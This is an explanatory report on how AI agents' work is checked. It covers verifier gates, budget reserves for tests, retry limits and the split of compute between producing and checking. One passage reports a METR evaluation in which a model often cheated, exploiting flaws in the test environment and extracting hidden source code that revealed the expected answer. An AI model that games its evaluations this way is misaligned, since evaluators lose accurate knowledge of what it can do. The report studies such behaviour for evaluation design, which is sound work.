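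In the example, FinVerify uses the solver Z3 to check whether the reported value can agree with the filed figures and the formula. Here "unsat" means FAIL, because the absence of a solution proves a conflict, whereas it meant PASS in a search for counterexamples. But the conflict counts as a violation only if the filing's labels or financial periods identify the inputs, not if the program guessed from their order which number is which.

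Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a language model acting as judge on five sets of answers. Both verifiers used Claude Haiku 4.5 and judged the same fixed answers, whose correctness was already known. The judge normally had to accept or reject each answer, and abstained only when there was no claim to judge or its reply was unusable. A "Direct" baseline accepted every answer that existed.

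| Set (number of answers) | Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | UNKNOWN | Correct among accepted | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning (357) | FinVerify | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| | judge | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% | 62.9% | 99.7% |
| FinQA (600) | FinVerify | 49 | 46 | 83 | 89.0% | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| | judge | 26 | 333 | 24 | 85.2% | 37.7% | 96.0% |
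| TAT-QA (600) | FinVerify | 43 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| | judge | 15 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% | 40.7% | 99.2% |
| FinanceBench-67 (67) | FinVerify | 4 | 6 | 17 | 87.9% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| | judge | 10 | 22 | 0 | 69.7% | 52.2% | 100.0% |
| XBRLFiling (600) | FinVerify | 1 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| | judge | 4 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% | 58.0% | 99.5% |

A heuristic should not be able to reject answers, as the judge's results on FinQA show. It rejected 400 answers, of which 333 were correct. If it were one check among several and its FAIL counted, the gate would discard all 333. Under FinVerify's rule, the rejected answers would become UNKNOWN and could go to a person. But that person would have to review 400 of the 600 answers, so a judge this strict would still be of little use.

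FinVerify does best on XBRLFiling, where it can recompute answers from the figures that companies filed in machine-readable form. FinVerify and the judge have almost equal coverage there, so their selective accuracies of 97% and 58% are directly comparable. But the judge had no access to the full filings, so the gap reflects FinVerify's better evidence as well as its better gate.

On FinQA and TAT-QA, both verifiers had only a passage and a table, and FinVerify still had far higher selective accuracy than the judge. But the Direct baseline scored higher than FinVerify, with 83.9% against 81.6% on FinQA and 90.9% against 90.0% on TAT-QA, and it had higher coverage. FinVerify did better than accepting everything only on the answers it accepted, a larger share of which were correct. It scored lower than the baseline because most of its rejections were of correct answers, 46 of 71 on FinQA and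 13 of 17 on TAT-QA.

Across all five sets, 147 of FinVerify's 416 rejections (35%) were of answers that are correct according to the reference labels. That rate is hard to reconcile with Guan and colleagues' description of a rejection as a proved violation. One possible reason for the errors is that a language model still prepares the inputs for the checks. FinVerify discards quotations that do not appear in the source, but a genuine quotation can still be labelled with the wrong period or unit, and a correct formula can then report a violation that doesn't exist. The team did not measure how often quotations are mislabelled in this way. A check should be allowed to return FAIL only if its inputs are as reliable as its rule.

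On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify made 21 false accepts, compared with the judge's 120, but 65 false rejects, compared with the judge's 12. About half of the 67 answers on which it abstained were correct. Of the answers it accepted, 76.7% were correct, far below the 95% that the shop's costs would require for a release. These results may also overstate how well FinVerify works, because Guan and colleagues derived the five protocols from the 190 wrong answers in this set. They also didn't test the gate without the restriction on heuristics, so the figures don't show how much that restriction contributes.

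*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for new algorithms and proofs and uses similar gates. Each gate takes the value 1, 0 or ⊥, where ⊥ means the evidence is unresolved, and only 1 admits a candidate. The candidate must be correct, withstand an attempt to refute the mechanism it relies on, and give the same result in an independent replay. The evidence must also support the specific claim, so a finite computation can't pass as a general theorem.

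EPOCH also records a cause for each failure. A scientific failure can steer later proposals away from the same idea, while an infrastructure failure leads to a limited recovery attempt and doesn't count against the idea. This is close to the ownership rule in *Bounded Loops*. When Guo and colleagues removed the step they call proof admission, the average normalised score on six benchmark tasks fell from 77.48 to 40.21. Because they removed the whole step and measured task performance, the experiment can't isolate the benefit of having ⊥ as a separate value.

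### How undecided runs change a headline figure

Anyone measuring an agent has to decide what to do with runs that gave no clear answer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time.

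The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
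|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Anything beyond 270 hours is well outside the range in which it trusts its tasks, and discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks without data.

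Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 out of 6 if the evaluator discards those runs, and 7 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the estimate from these ten runs can be below, at or above 20 hours. If u of n runs are undecided, the lowest and highest possible success rates differ by u/n, which is 40 percentage points here.

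Whether a cheating run is a FAIL or an UNKNOWN depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the evaluator is checking whether the model solves the task within the rules, the run is a FAIL. A release gate should fail it for the same reason it should fail an agent that delivers nothing. If the question is whether the model could have solved the task honestly, the run is an UNKNOWN, because cheating does not show that the model was unable to do so. METR's standard method can therefore underestimate a model's abilities, which matters when the purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous. For that judgement, METR relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks.

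METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provides newer measurements. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The human completion times used to calculate time horizons involve a similar choice. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and leaves out those who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double as new models are released, changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. This is one forum author's reanalysis, but it is plausible that the doubling time changed much less than the horizons, because raising all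 the horizons by a similar proportion barely affects their growth rate.

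## Why do agents run out of budget before they check, and how is a reserve held?

An agent can use up the time or tokens its checks need, as in the shop's run without a reserve. Production and checking usually draw on the same allowance, and the agent can always find another file to read or function to tidy before the final test.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents run out of budget before they check their work. For each of 222 tasks, an agent received the instructions and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a verifier, a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any proposed solution. The team hid the scoring cases, so the agent could test its program only on sample solutions it made itself. On 127 of the tasks, which concern code changes or the state of a simulated environment, the agent could execute up to 20 actions in the environment.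 Exploring the environment and testing the program both counted towards this limit.

The table covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two agent frameworks, Pi and Claude Code, each at two levels of reasoning effort. A run counts as hitting the limit if the agent asked for more executions than it was allowed. The last column covers the 32 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

| Framework | Effort | Hit the limit (of 127) | Hit it before writing any of the verifier (of 32) |
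|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | low | 4 | 0 |
| Pi | high | 77 | 30 |
| Claude Code | low | 21 | 7 |
| Claude Code | high | 98 | 20 |

At high effort, most runs hit the limit. In Pi, 30 of the 32 customer-service runs hit it before there was a verifier to test.

Yin and colleagues examined eight verifiers that agents had tested on a supposedly correct solution without ever getting a complete PASS. Each agent reported this in its final response but submitted the verifier anyway. In the scoring runs, the eight verifiers rejected all 72 correct solutions. The score for a task is the percentage of good solutions accepted plus the percentage of bad ones rejected, minus 100. Withholding the verifiers would have scored worse, because a missing verifier scores −100, while one that rejects everything scores 0.

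The 72 rejections came from wrong rules in the verifiers. Yin and colleagues point out that the spent budget did not directly cause them, because the scoring runs had their own budget. In one banking task, the verifier's list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup that the task allows. The agent's test failed because no executions remained, but its sample solution didn't use the lookup either, so a completed test would probably have passed and left the fault in place. Four of the eight verifiers came from Pi at low effort, where only 4 of 127 runs hit the limit, so a lack of executions may not explain all the failed tests. The team selected the eight to explain failures it had seen, so they can't show how common the problem is.

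Running out of budget didn't clearly lower the scores either. From low to high effort, the overall score rose by 0.5 points in Pi and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. On tasks about the state of an environment, it fell by 5.4 points in Pi and 3.6 in Claude Code, but on code tasks, which have the same limit, it rose by 3.8 and 1.4. The extra reasoning may have made up for the lost tests, or those tests may have found little.

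### A ledger for the bug fix

Suppose the online shop gives its agent 100,000 tokens to repair the voucher bug. A test run uses 8,000 tokens, mostly because the model has to read the log, and the closing report uses 4,000. The reserve for two test runs and the report is 2 × 8,000 + 4,000 = 20,000 tokens, so the agent must stop production when it has used 80,000.

Suppose also that the agent has a working patch after 70,000 tokens but, unless something stops it, keeps tidying the code until it has used 97,000. The test server is down during the first test run.

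| | No reserve | Reserve of 20,000 | Reserve of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 97,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| First test run | cannot afford it | 8,000, UNKNOWN | 8,000, UNKNOWN |
| Second test run | cannot afford it | 8,000, PASS | 8,000, FAIL |
| Report | cannot afford it | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Left over | 3,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Result | working patch, UNKNOWN | working patch, released | unfinished patch, FAIL |

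Without a reserve, the shop has a good patch but can't tell that it's good. If the shop reserves 60,000 tokens, production stops before the patch works, and 40,000 tokens remain that the agent may not use to repair it.

The second test run is useful if the first one crashes, but it is less useful after a FAIL, because the agent needs production tokens to repair the patch and has none left after spending all 80,000. To make use of a FAIL, the agent has to test earlier. Within the same total of 100,000 tokens, it could run the first test after 60,000 tokens of production, spend the remaining 20,000 on the repair, and use the second run on the repaired patch.

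A reserve makes no difference to a task that finishes early, since enough tokens for testing would remain anyway. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for each of 100 bug reports. It has a good patch by 40,000 tokens in 35 cases, between 40,000 and 80,000 in another 45, and between 80,000 and 88,000 in 5. In 20 of the first 80 cases, it keeps editing until the tokens are gone. If one test run is enough, 65 good patches can be tested and reported without a reserve. These are the 60 where the agent stopped in time and the 5 late ones, which leave at least 12,000 tokens. A reserve of 20,000 stops the editing at 80,000 tokens and raises the total to 80, because it allows the 20 untested patches to be tested but rules out the 5 late ones. A reserve of 60,000 stops the editing at 40,000 and lowers the total to 35.

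The case for a reserve depends on how often the agent keeps using tokens after it has a good patch, compared with how often it needs the last tokens to get one. The shop can estimate both from its logs by testing saved copies of old patches. Those estimates are enough to set the reserve for a fixed list of checks, but not to find the best division of compute between producing and checking in general.

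No published experiment appears to vary the size of a fixed reserve while holding the total budget constant. Yin and colleagues recommend reserving executions for testing the final verifier but did not evaluate this advice. The case for a fixed reserve is therefore indirect, resting on arithmetic like the shop's and on evidence that agents run out of budget. A direct test would run one agent on the same tasks with 100,000 tokens each time, vary the reserve between, say, 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, and count the good and bad patches released at each size.

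### Telling the agent what is left

The simplest way to protect the reserve is to tell the agent how much it has spent and rely on it to stop. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a module for this called Budget Tracker. It gives the agent a short guide to using tools at different budget levels and, after every tool response, tells it how many calls to each tool it has used and how many remain. The paper tests the module on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a limit of 100 calls for each tool.

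Across three models from 2025 and three sets of questions, the tracker raised average accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Each average comes from only three runs, and some of the differences are within the spread between runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the results were:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
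|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| with tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker matched the accuracy of the larger limit at 31% lower cost. At the same limit of 10, however, the agent with the tracker spent more than the one without it. These agents mostly had the opposite problem to the shop's. They stopped with calls to spare, and an agent allowed 100 searches made about 14. The tracker's note includes an instruction to make the best use of the remaining resources, which helps an agent that stops too soon but does not protect a reserve. If the shop used such a note, the note should show how much remains of the 80,000 tokens, not of the 100,000.

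BATS, a larger system by the same team, also plans and checks according to the remaining budget. It keeps a tree-shaped checklist of steps, including failed ones so that the agent doesn't repeat them. When the agent proposes an answer, a verification module marks each constraint in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. The module returns SUCCESS if all are satisfied, and CONTINUE if several are unverifiable but the line of search looks promising and enough budget remains. It returns PIVOT if it finds a contradiction or too little budget remains to pursue that line, and the agent then tries another approach.

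When evidence is missing, the agent therefore keeps searching while it has budget, which is a sensible use of an UNKNOWN. Liu and colleagues report higher accuracy at lower cost than with competing methods. But the run ends when any tool's budget is gone, and a model then picks the best of the verified answers. The budget counts only tool calls, and the verification module apparently works by rereading what the agent has already found, so it doesn't use up searches. The shop's tests, by contrast, draw on the same token budget as its editing.

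### Stopping production at the line

A pipeline can enforce the limit itself by checking usage against it between steps. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) does this for agents that repair chip designs under limits on tokens, time and tool calls. The program that runs the agent checks the limits before each model call and after each tool finishes. Bhadra calls this "cooperative rather than preemptive", because nothing interrupts a call that is already running.

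In the shop, the agent might have spent 79,000 tokens when the pipeline last checks its usage. If the next call uses 15,000, production ends at 94,000, and the remaining 6,000 are too few for a test run. To be safe, the pipeline would have to refuse new calls after 65,000 tokens or cap the length of each reply so that it doesn't use any of the reserve.

A pipeline that cuts replies short to save tokens for a test may end up with nothing to test. Bhadra first limited seven models to 4,096 tokens of output per task when they wrote chip designs from scratch, and GPT-5 returned no usable code on 22 of 60 tasks. With 16,384 tokens, it always returned code, and the number of designs that passed rose from 28 to 43. Other conditions also changed between the two runs, including the program that extracts the code from each reply, so Bhadra does not attribute the whole rise to the cap.

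A stricter pipeline can interrupt the worker during a step. Bhardwaj and colleagues adopted this approach in *Bounded Loops* after finding that their own time limits did not work. All 69 loops in their catalogue had a declared limit, but the engine checked the time only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default setting stopped it. The engine now calculates the remaining time just before each attempt and waits no longer than that for the worker.

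Enforcing the limits exposed a second mistake. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker used in testing needed only 0.4 seconds. The team now allows 90 seconds per attempt, based on the 75th percentile of 31 measured turns. The shop should likewise base its 8,000-token reserve on real test runs, but probably at a higher percentile, since a reserve that covers only three in four test runs would leave the fourth UNKNOWN.

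*Bounded Loops* also has a reserve, but uses it to record what the worker tried rather than to run checks. If the declared limit is W seconds and the reserve is r, work stops at W − r, and the worker gets one last turn of at most r seconds to write a note. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and a reserve of 100, work stops at 900. Without the note, the next run would start from the same point with the same budget and might fail in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues take r out of W because adding it on top would let the run exceed its declared limit.

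The gate has a separate time limit, G, so the whole run can last W + G. In the released engine G equals W, so a loop with a declared limit of 1,000 seconds can take 2,000. GateTruth also runs its final tests after the agent has stopped, however much of its budget the agent has used. A separate allowance protects the checks just as well as a reserve, but the buyer has to add the two limits to know the most a run can use. The shop wants 100,000 tokens to cover everything, so it has to set aside part of that total for the tests.

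Whichever method they choose, teams can easily mistake a limit in a settings file for one that is enforced. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces the limit. When they deleted theirs, a loop with a 2-second limit ran for 60.1 seconds.

### What to record when the budget is gone

Even a well-sized reserve can run out, and the verifier must still record a result. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier called Sauron that grades an agent's recorded run against a list of criteria, such as whether the agent consulted a certain bank account before reporting a total. Sauron marks each criterion MET or UNMET. It investigates related criteria together, and its budget grows with their number. By default, a group of four gets 50 turns, 850,000 tokens and 30 minutes.

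If any of these runs out, Sauron gets one extra turn to decide the remaining criteria from evidence it has already verified, but it may not look for more. This turn comes on top of the budget, the arrangement that Bhardwaj and colleagues rejected. Any criterion still open after that becomes UNMET with a marker for missing evidence, and the model's instructions include the sentence "There is no abstention."

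UNMET with the marker contains much the same information as UNKNOWN if the next program reads the marker. A program that reads only the verdict will treat an unfinished investigation as a failure by the agent. This matters particularly if the verdicts serve as training rewards, as Sanayei and colleagues propose for future work, because the agent would lose reward when its verifier ran out of tokens. The marker also covers criteria that are ambiguous or lack a source, so it does not by itself show whether a larger budget would help.

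Defaulting to UNMET isn't always cautious, either. Some of Sauron's criteria describe bad behaviour and are MET if it occurred. If the criterion is "the agent deleted a customer's record" and the budget runs out during the search, the default of UNMET clears the agent. UNKNOWN avoids this because its meaning doesn't depend on how the criterion is worded.

The default seems to have done little harm in Sanayei and colleagues' main test. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron disagreed with human graders on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and five causes, including an exhausted budget, together accounted for only 17 of those disagreements. A verifier with tighter limits would use the default more often.

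Running out of budget can be the reason for a verdict, but it isn't a verdict. In *Bounded Loops*, a run that uses up its attempts without a PASS ends as HALT, which distinguishes it from a run that stopped because the gate couldn't judge the work. If the shop's gate has tested and rejected ten patches when the budget runs out, the last verdict is still FAIL. If the budget runs out before the tests can settle whether a patch works, the verdict is UNKNOWN, and the recorded reason should include the shortfall, for example "no tests run, 5,000 tokens short", so that readers know how much more budget an answer would need.

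## How should compute be divided between producing work and checking it?

Compute can go toward producing more candidates for the gate to choose from or toward more checking, which can make each PASS more reliable. The right balance depends mainly on how often the agent succeeds and how often the verifier passes bad work.

### How much good work is among the work that passes?

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 300 are good. The verifier passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 270 good and 70 bad patches pass, and 79% of the accepted work is good. If only 50 of the 1,000 patches are good, the same verifier passes 45 good and 95 bad ones, and only 32% of the accepted work is good.

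In general, if s is the share of candidates that are good, t the share of good candidates that pass and f the share of bad candidates that pass, then

share of accepted work that is good = st / (st + (1 − s)f).

Writing this as odds makes the verifier's contribution easier to see. Before the check, the odds that a patch is good are s / (1 − s), and a PASS multiplies them by t/f, which is 9 here. Given its costs, the online shop should release a patch only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. A verifier with t = 0.9 can reach those odds only if f is at most about 2% when 30% of patches are good, or about 0.25% when 5% are good.

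Writing ten times as many patches doesn't raise the share of accepted patches that are good. With 3,000 good patches among 10,000, 2,700 good and 700 bad ones pass, so the share is still 79%. As long as the three rates stay fixed, extra production increases the amount of accepted work but not its quality. But if the verifier never passes bad work, as with a sound proof checker, the share is 100% for any s above zero, and a false reject only requires another attempt.

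### Retrying until something passes

Suppose the agent can't repair a certain bug, so all its patches are bad, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the gate. If the agent gets up to ten tries, the chance that the gate releases a bad patch is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a limit of three tries, it is about 27%.

The shop doesn't know in advance which bugs the agent can't repair. Suppose that for 80 of 100 bug reports, half of the agent's patches are good, and for the other 20, none are. The gate releases the first patch that passes, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 as before. On average, the results would be:

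| Limit on tries | Good patches released | Bad patches released | Share good | Reports with no release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 6.0 | 86% | 58.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 12.4 | 84% | 24.6 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 15.9 | 81% | 14.3 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 21.0 | 77% | 7.1 |

Raising the limit from five to ten tries adds about two good patches and five bad ones. The share of good work falls because the reports still open after several failures are mostly those the agent can't handle. The chance that a passing patch is good drops from 86% on the first try to 8% on the tenth, so the gate should record the number of tries along with the PASS.

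A retry limit prevents the worst of this. When the agent reaches it, the rejected patches keep their FAIL verdicts, but the task's result is UNKNOWN, because those failures don't show that the bug can't be fixed, or even that the agent could never fix it. The shop can then hand the bug report to its programmer.

In practice, attempts are rarely independent. If bad patches pass because no test covers the faulty behaviour, ten similar patches will probably all pass or all fail, so retrying adds less risk than the calculation suggests. Retrying may add more risk than the calculation suggests if the agent reads the test output and edits its patch until the tests pass.

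Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about language models that write code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks whose original tests miss many errors. They accepted any solution that passed the original tests and used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether it was correct.

Even with unlimited tries, many of the weaker models couldn't match a single try by GPT-4o, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. The formula predicts part of the gap without this explanation, because a lower s reduces the share of good work even if f stays the same. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

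They then scored each released solution, with a reward of 1 if it was correct and a penalty if it was wrong. If nothing passed within the limit, the reward was zero, so the experiment in effect allowed abstention. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though nothing was deducted for each try. With a penalty of 10, their mathematical model gave a best limit of zero for almost every language model, which means not attempting the task. In the shop's example, the best limit would be two tries with a penalty of 4 and zero with a penalty of 10.

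Their mathematical model also shows that a solution that passes the tests is less likely to be correct if earlier attempts were rejected. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, meaning Llama succeeds on 87% of tries, and the rest are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests catch 75% of wrong solutions. After one rejection, the probability that the task is easy falls from 58% to 17%. A solution that passes on the first try is correct about 84% of the time, compared with about 42% for one that passes on the third try.

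These numbers vary a lot between models. With more tries, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so their best limits were much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference, so a team has to measure its own agent before choosing a limit.

### More solutions or more reviews?

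Stroebl and colleagues treated compute as unlimited. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a limited amount. In majority voting, a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is chosen without any check. In written-out verification, the model also reviews each solution step by step, sometimes more than once, and ends each review with a yes or no. The solution with the highest average probability of "yes" is chosen.

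The compute accounting is simple. A model with P parameters performs about 2P operations for each token it writes, so if the same model solves and reviews, only the number of tokens matters. If a solution costs one unit and a review costs λ units, then S solutions with V reviews each cost

C = S(1 + λV).

Voting uses no reviews (V = 0), so S solutions take S units of compute. Singhi and colleagues set λ, the compute for one review relative to one solution, to 2 for models they had fine-tuned to write reviews and to 1 for models they only prompted. With λ = 2, 8 solutions with 32 reviews each take 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 units, enough for 520 solutions without reviews. Earlier studies had compared the methods at the same number of solutions, which made reviews look efficient because the compute they used wasn't counted.

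At equal compute, voting did better than reviews on small budgets and worse on large ones. The table shows how much compute reviews needed relative to what voting needed for its best result. MATH and AIME contain high-school competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model and test | Reviewer | Compute to match voting | Compute for the larger gain | Gain over voting |
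|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond | prompted | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, reviews need "up to 8×" the compute to match voting, but the Qwen model needed 64 times as much. The gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because the MATH test used only 128 problems and the GPQA test 64. A gain of 3.8% on MATH is about five problems.

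Voting does well at first because each extra solution adds a vote, but it stops improving at around 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. After that, more votes for a popular wrong answer don't help, while a reviewer can still pick out a correct answer that few solutions reached. This explains why reviews helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where they raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting. The quality of the reviews also matters, since the fine-tuned reviewer reached the same accuracy as the prompted one with up to 16 times less compute. In most cases, good results took at least 32 reviews per solution, which suggests that a single review is unreliable.

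For budgets large enough to make reviews worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues also found the numbers of solutions and reviews per solution that gave the highest success rate at each compute budget, C, and fitted a curve to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of reviews per solution as C^0.39, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many reviews of each. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as reviews.

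V counts the reviews of each solution, so reviewing takes a share of the compute equal to λV / (1 + λV). With λ = 2, that share is two-thirds for one review per solution and 94% for eight. Because V grows with the budget, reviewing's share grows too, even though the number of solutions rises faster than V.

### Scores instead of written reviews

Written reviews take a lot of compute because the model has to produce them token by token. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a verifier that reads a solution once and returns a single number. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, and used it on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model.

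Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2% of the computation needed to write them. Scoring took 1.66 seconds, while writing the solutions took about 24 minutes. Reviewing each solution twice with Heimdall, a verifier that writes out its reasoning, took 57 minutes.

With 32 solutions per problem, the ways of choosing an answer compared as follows:

| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
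| one solution, no choice | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME 2025, picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting, and on AIME generally it fell further behind as the number of solutions grew. This is another form of the retry problem, because every extra wrong solution is another chance for the verifier to score one too highly.

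Combining scores with votes limits the damage from a mistakenly high score. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and a fourth gives 15, with a score of 0.95. Picking the solution with the highest score gives 15, but a weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, gives 12, by 1.6 to 0.95. If a fifth solution also gives 15, with a score of 0.8, the total for 15 rises to 1.75 and it wins, although 12 still has more votes.

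At equal compute, the combined methods beat Heimdall's double reviews up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one graphics processor. They had more solutions to choose from, since scoring used almost none of the budget. Above that level, extra solutions added little and the written reviews did better. The advantage over plain voting is small, however, at 2.5 percentage points, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem AIME paper. Montgomery and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, but these come from redrawing solutions to the same problems and don't measure how the method would do on new ones.

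### How often to check during a solution

A verifier can also score an unfinished solution, so that the model can drop a bad approach early. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of steps, g, between checks. Its method scores several partial solutions, keeps the best few, and extends each by g − 1 steps. It then writes several alternatives for the next step and checks again. The method checks after every step when g = 1, and only at the end when g is the length of the whole solution.

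Checking after every step was often wasteful. A step was just a block of text ending in a blank line, and more than half of the verifier's scores changed by less than 1% of their range over two steps. With a strong solver, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 87.5% for checking every step, and used a quarter of the compute. A weaker solver did best with a check after every step.

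Chen and colleagues then chose g for each difficulty level from the results on 250 separate problems. With 64 solutions per problem, this gave 90.1% accuracy at about half the compute, compared with 87.0% for checking every step and 87.6% for checking only at the end. Most of the saving came from writing fewer alternatives rather than running fewer checks.

Less frequent checks generally worked better with larger budgets, while more frequent checks worked better on harder MATH problems. AIME problems are harder still, yet less frequent checks tended to do better on them at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that these problems may benefit from a wider search, or that the verifier's scores may be less useful on them.

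*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) proposes a theory in which frequent checks are worthwhile when the problem is hard or the budget is large. Its formula for a verifier's precision is the accepted-work formula with t = α and f = 1 − α, where α is the verifier's accuracy. Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of the budget.

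Krasniqi and colleagues' measurements support their claim about difficulty better than their claim about budget. On hard problems, checking every step beat checking only the end by 2.6 percentage points with 4 solutions and by 7.7 points with 32. On easy problems, checking only the end did better at both budgets, although they write that checking every step wins everywhere with 32 solutions. The theory is also inconsistent. Its symbol for difficulty stands for the probability that a single attempt is correct, so a higher value means an easier problem, but their explanation of the main theorem treats a higher value as a harder problem. They also used different verifier models for the two kinds of check, which may account for some of the difference in results.

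For now, it is reasonable to check more often when the solver is weak, but the effect of a larger budget is still unclear. A team can use its own past tasks to choose the interval between checks, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Adaptive allocation and a fixed reserve

The best amount of checking differs between tasks, so a pipeline can try to set it as the work proceeds. *Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) describes AVA, a controller that divides a user's budget among search, extra samples and verification. AVA allocates compute by estimating how uncertain the current result is and how much reliability further work would add. It can stop its sequence of checks early, so an easy task can use less of the budget than a hard one.

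Patel tested AVA with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on mathematics, questions that require several facts, and short programming tasks. At the same level of reliability, AVA used less compute than fixed-depth search, voting or always verifying, and its accuracy was comparable.

Related methods use the same idea at different points. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) uses scores for individual steps to choose which lines of reasoning to drop or expand, and scores for whole solutions to select the final answer. On AIME 2024 and another hard set, its reported accuracy was several times that of simply scaling up compute. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang use a controller to decide whether to keep a model's first answer or verify it. They point out that further reasoning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so skipping a check may sometimes improve accuracy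 as well as save compute. This risk is greatest when the verifier can rewrite the answer, whereas a test suite that only returns a verdict leaves the patch unchanged.

*Compute When Worth It* treats the stopping rule as a way to limit the error rate while using as little compute as possible. The method stops the reasoning when the model's confidence reaches an upper threshold, which risks a wrong answer, and it adds a lower threshold for giving up. A software team could use a lower threshold instead of a fixed retry limit, giving up on a bug when the estimated chance of a good patch becomes too small.

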